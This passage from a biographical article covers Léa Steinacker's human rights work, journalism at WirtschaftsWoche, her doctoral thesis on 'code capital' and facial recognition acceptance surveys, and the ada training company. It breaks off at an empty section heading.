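# Léa Steinacker: journalist, AI researcher and co-founder of ada

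## Education, human rights work and journalism at WirtschaftsWoche

Léa Steinacker (born 1989) is a German social scientist, journalist and entrepreneur who works on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects society. Her website mainly features the training company ada, a doctoral thesis with its own method for analysing AI systems, and a bestselling German book about AI from 2024, co-written with Miriam Meckel. She came to the subject after several years of human rights work, mostly on sexual violence in wars.

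### School and Princeton

Steinacker learned to program at 12, as she recalled twenty years later in the acknowledgements of her doctoral thesis, *Code Capital* (2022). A second cousin, a computer scientist, taught her HTML and CSS, the languages that set the structure and look of a web page, and then Visual Basic, in which she wrote small programs with buttons and if-then loops. She then earned her first money by designing a website. For the next decade, however, her plans had little to do with computers.

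She grew up in Walsrode, a town in Lower Saxony, and spent a year in Australia at 15. From 2005 to 2007 she attended UWC Atlantic, an international boarding school in Wales, where she took the International Baccalaureate. The fullest account of what followed is The Browser's *Lea Steinacker on Ada and ada*, an interview she gave shortly after defending her doctorate. In it she traces her interest in human rights to a few courses and encounters at the school. The interviewer is an old schoolfriend, so the questions are friendly and easy, but the sequence of events matches the dated documents.

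Steinacker graduated from Princeton University in 2011 with a bachelor's degree (A.B.) in international affairs and a certificate, similar to a minor, in African studies. Her major combined politics, history and ethics. She also studied Arabic and Swahili, and went to Cairo to practise her Arabic. According to some accounts, she spent a year there, but she describes it as a semester. While in Cairo, she interned at the Egyptian Center for Women's Rights, according to Princeton University's *Labouisse winners to pursue social justice for the underserved* (2011). At Princeton, she was president of the student group Speak Out Against Sexual Violence and led a peer education team on LGBT issues.

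Steinacker's Princeton senior thesis, "An ecological approach to the risks of female sex workers in rural ...", grew out of summers in East Africa. She interviewed 99 sex workers about the full range of risks they faced and considered how policy might address them. In public health, an "ecological" approach looks for the causes of a person's risk at several levels, such as the household, the community and the law, as well as in that person's own behaviour. A university scholarship in global health paid part of the research costs. In a prize announcement, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck, who supervised the thesis, praised the "thought, research and sheer energy" that Steinacker put into activism.

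### The Labouisse year

Princeton gave the Henry Richardson Labouisse '26 Prize to Steinacker and one other student in April 2011. The prize dates from 1984 and supports research in developing countries by graduating students who intend to make a career in development. Each winner received $25,000, enough for a year of service and research. Steinacker's topic was gender-based violence in crises, specifically how aid organisations, clinics and courts deal with rape during and after wars and natural disasters.

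According to Princeton University, Steinacker planned to start with two months in Australia, learning the ethics and methods of research on sexual violence from Anthony Zwi, a public health and human rights scholar at the University of New South Wales. She would then spend three months in Rwanda with the nonprofit AVEGA Agahozo, helping to document rapes committed during the 1994 genocide and supporting the national human rights commission. Next, she would spend three months in Malaysia with an International Planned Parenthood Federation programme that provides reproductive health care in emergencies, and three in Bosnia and Herzegovina at Medica Zenica, a centre that offers traumatised women medical care and counselling. She would then return to Australia to write.

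The year may not have followed this plan exactly. The biography in Princeton in Africa's *Léa Steinacker*, written after most of the year had passed, lists Australia, Rwanda and Bosnia-Herzegovina but not Malaysia. She may not have gone to Malaysia, or the biography may have omitted it for brevity.

When she won the prize, Steinacker was considering law school, a master's degree in refugee studies and a doctorate in global health. She must have turned to technology later, since it was not among these options.

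### Eastern Congo and the first dispatches

In 2012, Princeton in Africa, an organisation that places recent graduates in year-long posts on the continent, sent Steinacker to the Democratic Republic of Congo. She has described the move as a practical test of whether anyone could do something about sexual violence in conflict, which she had spent a year studying.

The NGO she joined in the east of the country made fairly modest use of technology. Steinacker told The Browser that projects used radio, for example, to train local journalists to report on human rights abuses. She said GIS mapping, which ties data to places on a map, also helped staff see how the movements of different rebel groups affected communities. She became curious about the technology behind the projects and decided to go back to university to study it.

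An earlier biography, re:publica's *Léa Steinacker*, written for a 2017 conference on digital society, gives a slightly different account, in which she discovered the effects of digital media while evaluating crisis interventions and analysing extremists' propaganda on social networks. The two accounts are compatible, since she may well have done all of these things. In both, she encountered the technology in use during a conflict before she studied it. That order seems to have shaped her later work on AI, which repeatedly returns to the people who use a system and the people it affects.

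Her first traceable journalism also came from Congo. In November 2012 her hometown newspaper, the Walsroder Zeitung, ran her first-person reports from Bukavu, a city at the southern end of Lake Kivu, in a series it called a foreign diary. The report of 5 November compared a scene there to the weekly market in Walsrode. By 21 November the headline was that the political situation threatened to escalate. According to MONUSCO, the United Nations peacekeeping mission in the country, M23 rebels had seized Goma, the main city at the northern end of the lake, the day before, and government troops were retreating towards South Kivu, Bukavu's province. Steinacker was evacuated from Bukavu. She speaks of a full year with the NGO, but it is unclear where she spent the rest of it.

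Steinacker had already spent summers during her student years covering political news on the radio, including an internship at a station in Hanover. The Bukavu pieces are her earliest reports with a date and a headline.

Steinacker's human rights work came before her interest in AI and her doctorate. Princeton documents and newspaper reports date the NGO work to 2011 and 2012, and she finished the doctorate in 2022. London Speaker Bureau's biography, *Léa Steinacker*, wrongly has her completing the doctorate and "then" working for human rights organisations in Bosnia-Herzegovina, Rwanda and Congo, before she joined the management of WirtschaftsWoche in 2017. The error is probably just a misplaced sentence.

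### Harvard

In 2013 Steinacker won a McCloy Fellowship to study at the Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard University's school of public policy. The Studienstiftung, Germany's largest and oldest scholarship foundation for gifted students, awards the fellowship, which has sent German graduates to the Kennedy School for two years at a time since 1983 (Studienstiftung, *Das McCloy Academic Scholarship Program*, 2015). In 2021 the fellowship included a large contribution to tuition fees, a monthly stipend, a travel allowance and a lump sum for getting started, and the foundation ranked it among the best-funded graduate scholarships in Germany (Studienstiftung, 2021). The terms for Steinacker's intake may have differed somewhat.

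She graduated in 2015 with a Master of Public Policy, focusing on digital media. She later said she chose the degree to study where technology, social justice and journalism meet. In February 2015 she and two fellow students attended part of the first White House Summit on Countering Violent Extremism, where officials, companies and academics compared ways of preventing extremism through local communities. According to the Belfer Center's *Harvard Kennedy School Students Attend the White House Summit*, Farah Pandith, a fellow at the center and formerly the US government's special representative to Muslim communities, had recommended them. Steinacker's attendance fits the work on extremist propaganda described in the 2017 biography and suggests that security was still as much her field as technology.

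### WirtschaftsWoche and Miriam Meckel

WirtschaftsWoche is a German business weekly that belongs to the Handelsblatt Media Group, which also publishes the business daily Handelsblatt. Steinacker's biographies generally call WirtschaftsWoche the country's leading business magazine, and she has compared it to The Economist when explaining it to foreigners.

Miriam Meckel was appointed editor-in-chief of WirtschaftsWoche in November 2014, the first woman in the post. She came to the magazine from the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, where she was a professor of corporate communication and directed the institute for media and communication management. Before that she had been government spokeswoman and a state secretary in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state. She had also written about a digital future well before AI became a common topic in business magazines, including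 in a 2011 book subtitled "memories of a future without us". Steinacker says that while still in the United States she got in touch with a journalist from Germany and began to work with her on WirtschaftsWoche. The journalist was almost certainly Meckel, who has since been her partner in the livestream, the company, the research papers and the book.

Steinacker joined WirtschaftsWoche in 2015 as "digital scout". This is not a standard newsroom title, and the biographies do not describe the duties. She says she spent those years working out how the magazine should cover technology and what algorithms and AI would mean for markets, particular industries and jobs.

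In April 2017 Meckel moved from editor-in-chief to publisher. At a German magazine the publisher, or *Herausgeber*, usually represents the title and shapes its general direction, while the editor-in-chief runs the coverage. In the same month Steinacker went from digital scout to Chief Innovation Officer, which was more a development job than a reporting one. According to re:publica, she devised strategies, products and live events for the magazine, in consultation with Meckel and the newsroom, and judged which experimental formats and business models were worth trying. The clearest example of a format is the weekly livestream about digital developments that she and Meckel presented, which is mentioned in *Léa Steinacker*, a 2018 biography from Falling Walls, a Berlin science conference where she sat on a jury. These biographies are good evidence of what the job was but poor evidence of how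 well it went, because conference biographies usually come from the speakers themselves and none of these gives audience figures or says which products lasted.

### Algorithms as a subject

She kept writing alongside her management work, and AI became her main subject. During this period, for example, she interviewed Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab and founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. WirtschaftsWoche took its headline, "Algorithmen spiegeln uns wider" ("Algorithms mirror us"), from Buolamwini.

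Buolamwini had tested commercial face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. According to Fortune's *Joy Buolamwini*, it worked better on photographs of lighter-skinned men than on those of other people. Such software learns from large collections of photographs, and if a collection contains few dark-skinned faces, the software makes more mistakes on them. The mirror in the headline is therefore fairly literal, because the software's weaknesses reflect gaps in the pictures that people chose to collect.

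Steinacker has since taken up the argument. In an interview with The Browser, she credits Buolamwini, with co-authors Timnit Gebru and Deborah Raji, as the first to show this discrimination by experiment, and describes a similar problem in software that predicts crime from American police records. The police have stopped and arrested non-white people more often, partly because of racial profiling, but the arrest records look like plain facts about crime. A model that learns from them will also learn the profiling and present it as a forecast. Steinacker does not discuss how the forecasts then make the problem worse. If the police send more patrols where the model predicts crime, they will make more arrests there, and the new records will seem to confirm the forecast.

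The police case needs a different fix from the case Buolamwini studied. A developer can improve face software by adding the missing photographs, and Steinacker notes that companies had to improve their systems after the study. Adding more arrest records would not help in the same way, because the problem is how the police made the arrests.

She also partly blames design. The comparison to a mirror fits less well here because, unlike a mirror, a model depends on someone's choices about which facts to take into account and how much weight to give each one. Her example is the zip code. In American cities, this seemingly harmless part of an address reflects a long history of who could get housing where, so a developer who includes it brings race and class into the model without naming them. Steinacker makes the same point with objects designed for an assumed average user, such as helmets and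 virtual-reality glasses sized for men, or a drinking glass too big for a child's hand.

Finally, she argues that it matters who holds the finished tool. A system she might accept in the hands of a democratic government could be dangerous in the hands of anonymous hackers, she says, and sometimes it might be the other way round. She sums up her position with a line from the historian of technology Melvin Kranzberg, that technology is neither good nor bad, "nor is it neutral". Her position is reasonable but broad, because it helps readers see where to look for harm but gives little help in deciding which systems to forbid.

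Steinacker wrote a fortnightly column for WirtschaftsWoche called Code Capital. In 2017 re:publica described its theme as the interaction between technical innovations, people and the economy. A year later Falling Walls described the column in the past tense and gave its subject as the impact of algorithms on markets and democracy. According to the biography in NEXT Conference's *Léa Steinacker*, she coined the term "Code Capital" for the interplay of AI, markets and democracy. The idea is that code can work like capital by giving its owners power over other people. She gave the term a stricter meaning only later, in her doctoral thesis, which reused the name.

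While reporting on jobs, Steinacker and Meckel interviewed technology experts and the heads of large companies about the next five to ten years, and kept hearing that employees needed retraining. They first concluded that the magazine should report more on the subject, then decided to do some of the training themselves, which became ada.

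## The doctoral research on code capital and facial recognition

Steinacker's doctoral thesis at the University of St. Gallen, named after her magazine column, dates from February 2022. The German academic publisher Nomos published it as a 239-page book the same year. Her supervisors were Damian Borth, a computer scientist who works on machine learning, and Veronica Barassi, an anthropologist who studies data and digital media.

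### What technical assessments miss

In her thesis, Steinacker asks what gives an AI system its effect on society. Many institutions had already produced schemes for assessing AI, but she found a lot of them vague, too focused on the technology and too reliant on either-or stories about it.

Engineers can measure how often a face-matching program picks the wrong person. But the same program, with the same error rate, can unlock a phone for its owner or pick a protester out of a crowd. These uses differ in who runs the program, whose pictures they use and what the law allows, and a purely technical assessment leaves this out.

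Steinacker therefore treats AI as a sociotechnical system, meaning she considers the technology together with the people, institutions and rules around it. She reviews an old dispute in technology studies between determinists, who think technology develops by its own logic and society adapts, and constructivists, who think people's choices and conflicts shape it. She then moves towards "sociomateriality", the view that a technology's social and material sides are too entangled to study separately. On this view, design matters, but its effects depend on the setting.

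### Code capital

Code capital is Steinacker's term for the material and social features of an AI system that together give it the power to affect people. The material features include the model and the device it runs on. The social features include the stories its makers tell about it and the public's willingness to tolerate it.

She calls this capital because scholars have stretched the word before. It first meant money and goods that produce more wealth. Economists such as Gary Becker extended it to people's skills, and the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu extended it to education, taste and social connections. Steinacker cites both, and her last chapter discusses code capital in terms of accumulation, reproducibility and conversion, which are close to the properties Bourdieu saw in capital. Someone's connections, for instance, build up over time, lead to more connections and can turn into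 money through a job. AI systems are arguably similar. A company accumulates data and users, copies a trained model at little cost and converts the result into revenue or political influence.

The comparison with capital is imperfect because capital normally belongs to someone who can save, spend or lose it, whereas code capital includes public attitudes and laws that no developer owns. Code capital also has no unit, so nobody can say that one system has twice as much of it as another. The term is still a useful reminder that AI is a source of power.

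### The four parts of the CODE framework

To find a system's code capital, an analyst works through four headings: Conception, Operations, Data and Environment.

Conception is about the ideas and interests behind the system. It covers the people who frame the system for others, the narratives they use and the returns they expect on their investment. Steinacker calls these people "sensegiving actors", a term from research on organisations, where sensegiving means trying to influence how others understand something. For example, a company practises sensegiving when it presents its street cameras as a safety product.

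Operations, the technical part, covers the model, the user interface and the device. The interface can matter as much as the model. A police officer who sees a single match may act differently from one who sees ten candidates, even if the software did the same calculation.

Data covers how developers collect and prepare material for the model, and the ethical problems that arise in the process. It includes the gaps in photo collections that Joy Buolamwini exposed.

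Environment covers the world the system enters, including social acceptance and the limits set by regulation. It also includes the "sensemaking actors", who use or encounter the system and form their own view of it, which may be quite different from the one the makers had in mind.

Steinacker sees Conception and Environment as her main addition, because existing approaches tend to neglect them.

### A website of faces from the Capitol riot

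Her first case study was FacesOfTheRiot, a website that appeared in January 2021, shortly after supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol. It showed more than 6,000 pictures of faces in one large grid, according to WIRED's *This site published every face from Parler's Capitol riot videos* (2021). The pictures came from 827 videos posted on Parler, a social network popular with the American right. Most of the facts needed for an analysis under the four headings are in press reports from that month.

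The makers, who come under Conception, stayed anonymous. One of them told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that they wanted to make it easier for people to send tips to the FBI. Their narrative was civic help, and the return they hoped for was apparently better tips rather than money.

The main issue under Operations is the difference between detecting a face and recognising it. Detection software only finds the faces in a picture, while recognition software matches a face to a known identity or to other images. The co-creator insisted that the site used only detection and did not try to attach names. But WIRED reported that the makers also removed duplicates, which normally requires software to compare faces and decide which ones belong to the same person. That comparison is a form of recognition, even without names. The software also mistakenly picked up T-shirts printed with the face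 of Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York.

The interface linked each face to its video, a safeguard of sorts that let visitors check the context before reporting anyone.

The Data heading covers the source of the videos. A hacker known as donk_enby had led an effort to archive Parler's content after the riot, including videos and location data. The people filmed had not agreed to appear in what looked like a gallery of suspects, and some of them had probably done nothing wrong. The software extracted faces regardless of what the people were doing. On Twitter, the project said it still had to make sure that everyone shown was a rioter and had "no clue" when that would happen.

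The makers' restraint mattered less under Environment, because they did not control what visitors did. Steinacker cites a tweet demanding that everyone shown be convicted of sedition. A visitor could also save a picture and run it through recognition software elsewhere. Regulation offered limited protection. Portland had banned facial recognition by city departments and private businesses such as hotels in 2020, but a local ban would probably not have stopped an anonymous website that claimed only to detect faces.

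Steinacker concludes that even thoughtful aims can produce unwanted results, and that the choice of material features decisively affects how people use a system. The site is a good example of the first point, but the second is harder to establish from a single case because it would require comparing how visitors behaved with and without a particular feature.

### A speech project still in design

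The second case, VocallyYours, was a project to turn text into synthetic speech. Steinacker analysed it while it was still being designed, to see whether the framework could guide developers as well as explain a finished product.

Under Conception she discusses trust, new sources of revenue and the business model. Her sources include figures on audio advertising in Germany, Austria and Switzerland and a report on growing demand for podcasts and audiobooks during the pandemic, so the project was probably aimed at the German-speaking audio market. Under Data she adds a heading for storage that the riot website did not have, which makes sense because anyone who obtains recordings of a voice may be able to imitate it.

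Her main finding is that developers should forecast misuse, especially identity fraud, and plan for it before release. She also recommends including a wide range of people in the training data so that the system works for more users. This advice is most useful at the design stage, when changes are easier to make. It is unclear whether VocallyYours ever reached the public or whether the problems she foresaw occurred.

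### Facial recognition in four countries

Steinacker could support the Environment part for facial recognition with a large survey. In August and September 2019, she, Miriam Meckel and Genia Kostka, a professor of Chinese studies at Freie Universität Berlin, surveyed 6,633 people online in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) analyses the answers of the roughly 6,100 who had heard of the technology. The table shows the share who somewhat or strongly accepted facial recognition.

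| Country | Use in general | Private use | Government use |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 67% | 71% | 51% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| United States | 48% | 52% | 37% |
| Germany | 38% | 33% | 38% |

*The End of Anonymity?* (2020), an earlier account from Freie Universität Berlin, reports 47% for general use in the US and the same figures for the other countries.

In the first paper, Germany comes last for acceptance of facial recognition in general. The second paper, *Under big brother's watchful eye* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2023), puts Germany and the US together at the bottom, but it measures acceptance of official use in public. The first paper's figures explain the difference. American acceptance falls from 48% for use in general to 37% for use by the government, while German acceptance is 38% for both. Many Americans evidently accept private use of the software but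 not government use. The thesis uses a question about facial recognition "in public", which is closer to the second paper's measure.

The figures for private and government use need some caution, because the authors contradict them in the discussion section of the first paper. There they put British acceptance of private use at 30% instead of 50%, and name Germany, not the US, as the country with the lowest acceptance of government use.

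The authors also asked who should run such systems. Only 15% of German and 17% of Chinese respondents accepted a private company as the provider, and even in the US just 30% did. Far more accepted a partnership between the state and companies, with 48% in the US and 58% in Germany. The authors suspect that many respondents did not know that private companies are involved in almost all state surveillance technology.

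### Why people accept it

Kostka and colleagues ran a regression for each country to estimate how acceptance was linked to each factor, holding the others constant. The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of something in two groups. The odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both groups.

Acceptance of facial recognition was clearly linked to its perceived reliability in every country studied. In Germany, people who thought the technology more reliable than other ways of identifying someone had 1.83 times the odds of greater acceptance that other respondents had. In the US, the ratio was 2.70. If half of the other respondents accepted the technology, a ratio of 2.70 would mean that about 73% of those who thought it more reliable did.

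People who expected more efficiency were also more accepting in all four countries, and people who expected privacy violations or discrimination were less accepting. Convenience was linked to acceptance everywhere except in Germany. The authors say security was linked to acceptance in all four countries, but their odds ratio for China is 1.0, which would mean no link. Either the number is a misprint or the claim is too broad.

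Age, education and other personal characteristics mattered less, and their effects varied by country. People with high incomes were more accepting in China, the UK and the US, but in Germany their odds of acceptance were 41% lower than those of people with low incomes. Chinese respondents who expected more surveillance were less accepting, while Germans who expected it were more accepting. The researchers had predicted the reverse. Perhaps some Germans regarded surveillance as the purpose of the technology and approved of it.

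Kostka mainly attributes the high Chinese figure to habit. About 78% of Chinese respondents had knowingly encountered facial recognition, compared with 45% of Germans, Freie Universität Berlin reported, and Chinese shoppers could already pay by smiling at a camera. Kostka also mentions government propaganda and resignation. The regression partly supports the explanation based on habit, since people in China who often used the technology privately were more likely to accept it. But acceptance could also lead to use, because people who like a technology tend to use it more. The results on reliability and convenience have a similar problem, since people who already favour the software may rate it highly on everything.

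Their second paper found that people who trusted government institutions more were also more accepting of facial recognition, and that what people knew of their country's history of surveillance also shaped their views. Privacy concerns had the largest influence in all four countries.

People in East Germany had lived under the surveillance of a communist state, yet only 9% strongly opposed facial recognition, compared with 15% in the West. Kostka attributes this to a hope among many in the East for more order and stability. But the survey had only 172 respondents from the East outside Berlin, so the difference in overall acceptance, 40% against 37%, could easily be chance. The gap in strong opposition is somewhat more reliable.

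### How far to trust the survey

A Berlin survey firm recruited the participants through more than 100 apps, which offered vouchers, extra features or small payments for taking part. Researchers call this river sampling, because it reaches people as they pass through websites and apps. The firm set quotas for age and gender and weighted the answers to correct small imbalances. It revealed the topic only after people had agreed to take part, so enthusiasts for facial recognition could not seek the survey out.

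The result is still not a random sample. It leaves out people without internet access and probably includes too many who like technology, as Kostka and colleagues concede. They give a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, but that covers only chance variation, not this kind of bias. The German summary of the thesis calls the survey representative, which is too strong.

The authors concede other problems too. Some Chinese respondents may have hidden their objections for fear of the state, despite the promise of anonymity. A fifth of German respondents said they had seen facial recognition in streets and railway stations, but they had probably seen ordinary cameras, since only one station, Berlin Südkreuz, had tested it by then.

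The paper's main conclusion is also slightly overstated. The paper concludes that surveillance and control "are not foremost on the minds of citizens", who think more about convenience and security. Yet most respondents expected facial recognition to increase surveillance. The data support the narrower claim that expecting more surveillance predicted people's acceptance of the technology less consistently than expecting benefits did.

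Steinacker also worked on a survey about a much more speculative use of AI, a system that would infer people's political preferences from their data and vote for them. *AI Suffrage* (2022), by Suter, Meckel and colleagues, surveyed 6,043 people in four countries and found 39% support in Singapore, 37% in both Switzerland and the US, and 25% in Greece. In all four countries, people who thought the system would produce better policies were more likely to support it. The percentages are a rough guide at best, because the recruitment method was similar and the system was imaginary.

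### How well the framework holds up

The surveys support Steinacker's basic argument that people's reception of an AI system depends on more than its technology. They do not show that CODE is the best way to analyse such a system, since a researcher could run the same surveys without it.

The two case studies are a limited test as well. Steinacker devised the framework, chose the systems and analysed them herself. Both projects were also much smaller than a large platform or a national police database. A stricter test would give the same system to two separate teams and compare their conclusions. The teams might well disagree about which category an issue belongs in. Steinacker places ethical concerns under Data in the framework, but in her study of the riot website she discusses accuracy, privacy and abuse under Operations, and surveillance under Environment. This matters little for a checklist,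 which mainly has to make sure that nobody forgets a topic, but it matters more for the larger aim of giving engineers and policymakers a shared vocabulary. Other researchers do not seem to have adopted the framework so far.

The technology has also changed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*, the sociologist Schrape (2025) dates the arrival of AI chatbots in everyday life to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, nine months after the thesis. Steinacker's thesis covers generative AI in a section on systems that generate or alter content, and it cites the paper that introduced GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known critique of large language models. But its two main examples each had a fairly specific purpose.

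CODE's four headings suit a general-purpose model unevenly. Conception works well, because AI companies' promises and expected profits are a large part of what needs explaining. Data is still the right heading, but companies often disclose little about their training material, so an outside analyst may have little to put under it. Operations and Environment are harder to apply, because the same model can run a tutor for children and an assistant for programmers, with different interfaces, users and laws. It is probably best to analyse each product separately. For example, a school could use CODE to examine a tutoring chatbot and would learn a good deal about its pupils, the chatbot's interface and its own legal duties, but it would still depend on the model's developer for much of the information it needed under Operations and Data.

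Abuse is also harder to forecast for a general-purpose model. The designers of VocallyYours knew that their system would produce speech, so they could list the ways someone might abuse a voice. Users keep finding new things to do with a general-purpose model, so its developers cannot make as complete a list, and they would need to revise a CODE analysis from the design stage regularly after release.

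## Co-founding and leading ada

Steinacker did her doctoral research while helping to build ada, a project on technology and the future of work that the Handelsblatt Media Group launched in 2018. The project began with conferences and journalism and later became a training business. It is named after Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician often called the first computer programmer.

### A conference, a newsletter and a magazine

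The project started with Morals & Machines, a WirtschaftsWoche conference in Berlin on 27 and 28 June 2018. On the first evening Angela Merkel, then chancellor, talked on stage with Sophia, a humanoid robot from Hanson Robotics. Merkel ended the conversation by patting the robot on the shoulder, according to a tweet reproduced in Villa Aurora & Thomas Mann House's *Morals & Machines* (2018). The next morning Meckel interviewed the historian Yuval Noah Harari in a part of the programme that Steinacker moderated. The conference had 320 attendees and 19 speakers, by ada's own count in *Morals and Machines 2018*.

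ada then launched a newsletter and a podcast, followed by *ada Magazine*, a print quarterly of reports, interviews, portraits and essays. The design agency Edenspiekermann helped develop a trial version, which the team tested on readers before making the first issue.

On 12 October 2018 Meckel announced the venture in WirtschaftsWoche under the headline "Wir gehen mit 'ada' aufs Ganze" ("We're going all out with 'ada'"). The article was labelled "in eigener Sache", a phrase German media use for news about themselves. The headline suggests that ada was meant to be more than a supplement to the magazine, and the staffing is consistent with this. Meckel became ada's founding publisher and left WirtschaftsWoche in 2019, and Steinacker became ada's Chief Strategy Officer.

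Steinacker also continued to work as an interviewer. Her guests included Merkel and the novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie. The ada magazine published a piece with the same title as Adichie's best-known essay, "We should all be feminists".

The advertising seller iq digital described ada's whole range to potential advertisers in its *Themencluster "News & Magazine"*: a weekly newsletter called "Brief aus der Zukunft" ("Letter from the future"), 480 pages of magazine in total, several events a year and a training programme. The stated mission was to turn Germany into a country of 80 million digital pioneers, but the audience offered to advertisers was much narrower. Its members were 35 years old on average, well educated and successful in their careers. Such an audience is normal for a business publication, but this is also the kind of people ada later trained.

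In June 2019 the conference moved to the Frauenkirche, a church in Dresden, and drew 600 people, according to ada's *Morals and Machines 2019*. Its theme was whether AI could save humanity. In *Building Bridges*, the theologian Judith Klaiber objected that nobody had explained what "humanity" meant, or who would guarantee it and for whom. Her criticism is fair, and close to the one Steinacker later made of schemes for assessing AI in her thesis.

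### Three founding dates

Accounts date ada's founding to 2018, 2019 or 2020 because the name can refer to a media project, a training programme or a limited company. The media project dates from 2018. The training programme, the ada Fellowship, took its first participants in 2019. *Growth needs strong Roots*, the company's short history of itself, gives that year as ada's founding. The limited company, ada Learning GmbH, dates from October 2020. Steinacker's website gives 2018 as the year she co-founded "ada Learning", which combines the media project's date with the company's name.

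Steinacker and Meckel founded the company with Verena Pausder, an entrepreneur who had worked on digital education, and the Handelsblatt Media Group. ada's job advert for a *Learning & Technology Expert* names only the three women as founders and describes the company as independent since 2020. ada is independent in the sense that it became a separate legal entity, but this does not mean that the publishing group gave up its interest. As a co-founder, the group presumably held shares at the start.

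The Fellowship was already running when the founders formed the company, so they started with a product, a brand and some large customers. Training also had a commercial advantage over the magazine because one employer could buy dozens of places at once. The journalism continued in newsletters, podcasts and digital magazines, but it increasingly supported the training.

### How the Fellowship works

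The Fellowship lasts a year, and participants take it alongside their normal jobs. Employers buy the places and choose who gets them. ada recommends an internal competition in which staff submit short videos or texts explaining why they want to take part. It advises organisations with more than 1,000 employees to start with at least 20 people a year, so that participants can support each other and have some effect on the organisation. Each employer is supposed to appoint a "Fellow Lead" to coordinate its group.

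Most participants are middle managers or employees whom their companies expect to promote. Many work in marketing, product development, project management or sales. According to ada, the participants' average age is 39 and 47% are women.

After a joint kick-off, participants get access to an online platform with more than 15 modules in German and English. The subjects include AI, ethics, data, innovation management, leadership and resilience. In one video, Meckel and Steinacker teach "meta-leadership", which means deciding how to make decisions. Participants do not need to learn programming, but ada wants them to understand how algorithms and AI work and how they affect the economy and society.

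There are also weekly events for participants from all the organisations. A typical month has an hour-long expert lecture, a discussion of problems at work, an evening meeting with participants who live nearby and a day of working together.

The practical part is the Future Lab, which takes about 30 hours over three months. Participants form teams of four to six people from different organisations, and each brings a problem from their own employer. At the bank HypoVereinsbank, for example, participants made a tool for assessing how well a team's leaders adapt to change. Another group developed SmartQuote, which uses information about a customer to preselect suitable product specifications. Although ada presents these as successful projects, it does not publish results, such as how many people used the tools or whether they saved money.

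ada's *General Terms and Conditions* (2026) let both the client and ada use project results internally, which for ada includes teaching and similar work with other clients. Neither side may license the results to third parties, and both have a duty of confidentiality. A company might therefore prefer to bring a fairly ordinary problem to the Future Lab and handle its most sensitive ones in-house.

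The programme has no exams. Everyone receives a certificate, with a silver or gold award for those who do more of the learning and attend more events. The certificate is therefore better evidence of effort than of skill. Graduates can stay in the network as alumni, or as "ambassadors" who coach later participants.

The company estimates the total time at about 120 hours, though its own breakdown adds up to around 126 if a day at an event counts as eight hours. Participants also tend to set aside two hours a month for meetings within their own organisation, which would bring the total to about 150. For a group of 20, that is about 3,000 working hours, a considerable commitment on top of the fee.

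ada does not publish the fee for the Fellowship. The price is part of each client's order, and clients still have to pay if they nominate people late or if their people do not attend.

### Participant numbers and results

About 500 people took part in the first year, 30 of them from the consumer goods company Henkel, according to Henkel's *The future is now* (2019). All the later totals come from ada itself. Its job advert *Sales Manager (m/f/d)* lists more than 1,000 participants from more than 37 organisations, while its advert for a learning expert lists more than 2,500 from more than 70. Both count from 2019, so the lower figure is probably older. In 2025, ada's *Shaping the future* advertised a network of more than 2,000.

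These figures are minimums, so any calculation is rough. But if 500 people joined in 2019 and the total was between 2,000 and 3,000 six years later, the later groups were on average no larger than the first. The Fellowship evidently kept attracting employers but does not seem to have grown much from year to year.

No independent evaluation of the programme appears to exist. The most informative account is *Innovative and inspiring training*, Schnetgöke's interview on Deutsche Telekom's company blog with Krishneel Naidu, a designer at the company and one of its 30 participants in 2020. Naidu's department head had nominated him, and he first heard of the programme when his acceptance email arrived. Other colleagues got their places through an open application.

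Naidu liked the Fellowship. It introduced him to colleagues he would not otherwise have known, though only online because of the pandemic. He said the other benefit lay in realising how advanced his own team already was, "not in how many new things I personally learned". His team was already trying out some of the methods in the modules. He added that participants from other teams would take bigger changes back to their jobs.

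This is one person's view, on the website of a paying customer, from a year when the in-person events could not take place. It still suggests that the benefit depends heavily on how familiar a participant already is with new ways of working. A department that has changed little in years may have much more to learn than a design team at a telecoms company.

The testimonials on ada's website are weaker evidence, because they come from managers and participants at client companies and ada chose which ones to publish. Even a survey of all graduates would be hard to interpret, because ada tells employers to pick people who are already highly motivated. Such people might well have started new projects and won promotions without the course. A good test would compare graduates with equally motivated colleagues who applied but did not get a place. Large employers with more applicants than places could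 do this fairly easily.

### Shorter courses and AI tools

ada has since widened its range. It opened a limited number of Fellowship places to individuals, with start dates from September 2025, and it sells training in AI literacy with reference to the EU's AI Act. Since February 2025 the act has required companies that supply or use AI systems to take steps to ensure that their staff understand them well enough. This gave ada a new argument for employers who were not interested in a year-long programme.

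ada's *People leading intelligent systems, designing the future* describes three other products the company was promoting by 2026. ada Flow, from €39 a month, is an online platform where AI agents adapt exercises to the user's job and progress. ada Shift, from €19,500 for five people, is a 12-week course in which a team builds and deploys an AI tool for its own business. Growth Days, from €150 a ticket, are in-person meetings held four times a year. Shift's starting price of €3,900 per person gives some idea of what employers will pay for this kind of training, but the course is too different from the Fellowship to indicate what the Fellowship costs.

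The Fellowship was not one of the three, but it still existed. ada and the Siemens Stiftung, a foundation, invited students of science and technology subjects to apply by 17 May 2026 for places in the 2026–27 programme, according to ada's *Student Fellowship Siemens Stiftung 2026 2027*. It is unclear how many companies still send people for the full year.

The Fellowship was meant to give people a broad understanding of technology and its effects, including the ethics. ada promotes the new courses, Flow and Shift, mainly as a way to put AI into use and profit from it. Ethics is not part of the pitch, though the courses may still cover it. The Fellowship was closer to Steinacker's academic work.

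Little of the original journalism remains. An AI system, also called Ada, edits the company's newsletter, and staff approve the text. ada says the system organises knowledge and structures thoughts, and advertises reading and podcast tips from Meckel and Steinacker alongside the system's work. The 2026 terms still contain a clause protecting the editorial team's independence.

### Steinacker's roles and departure

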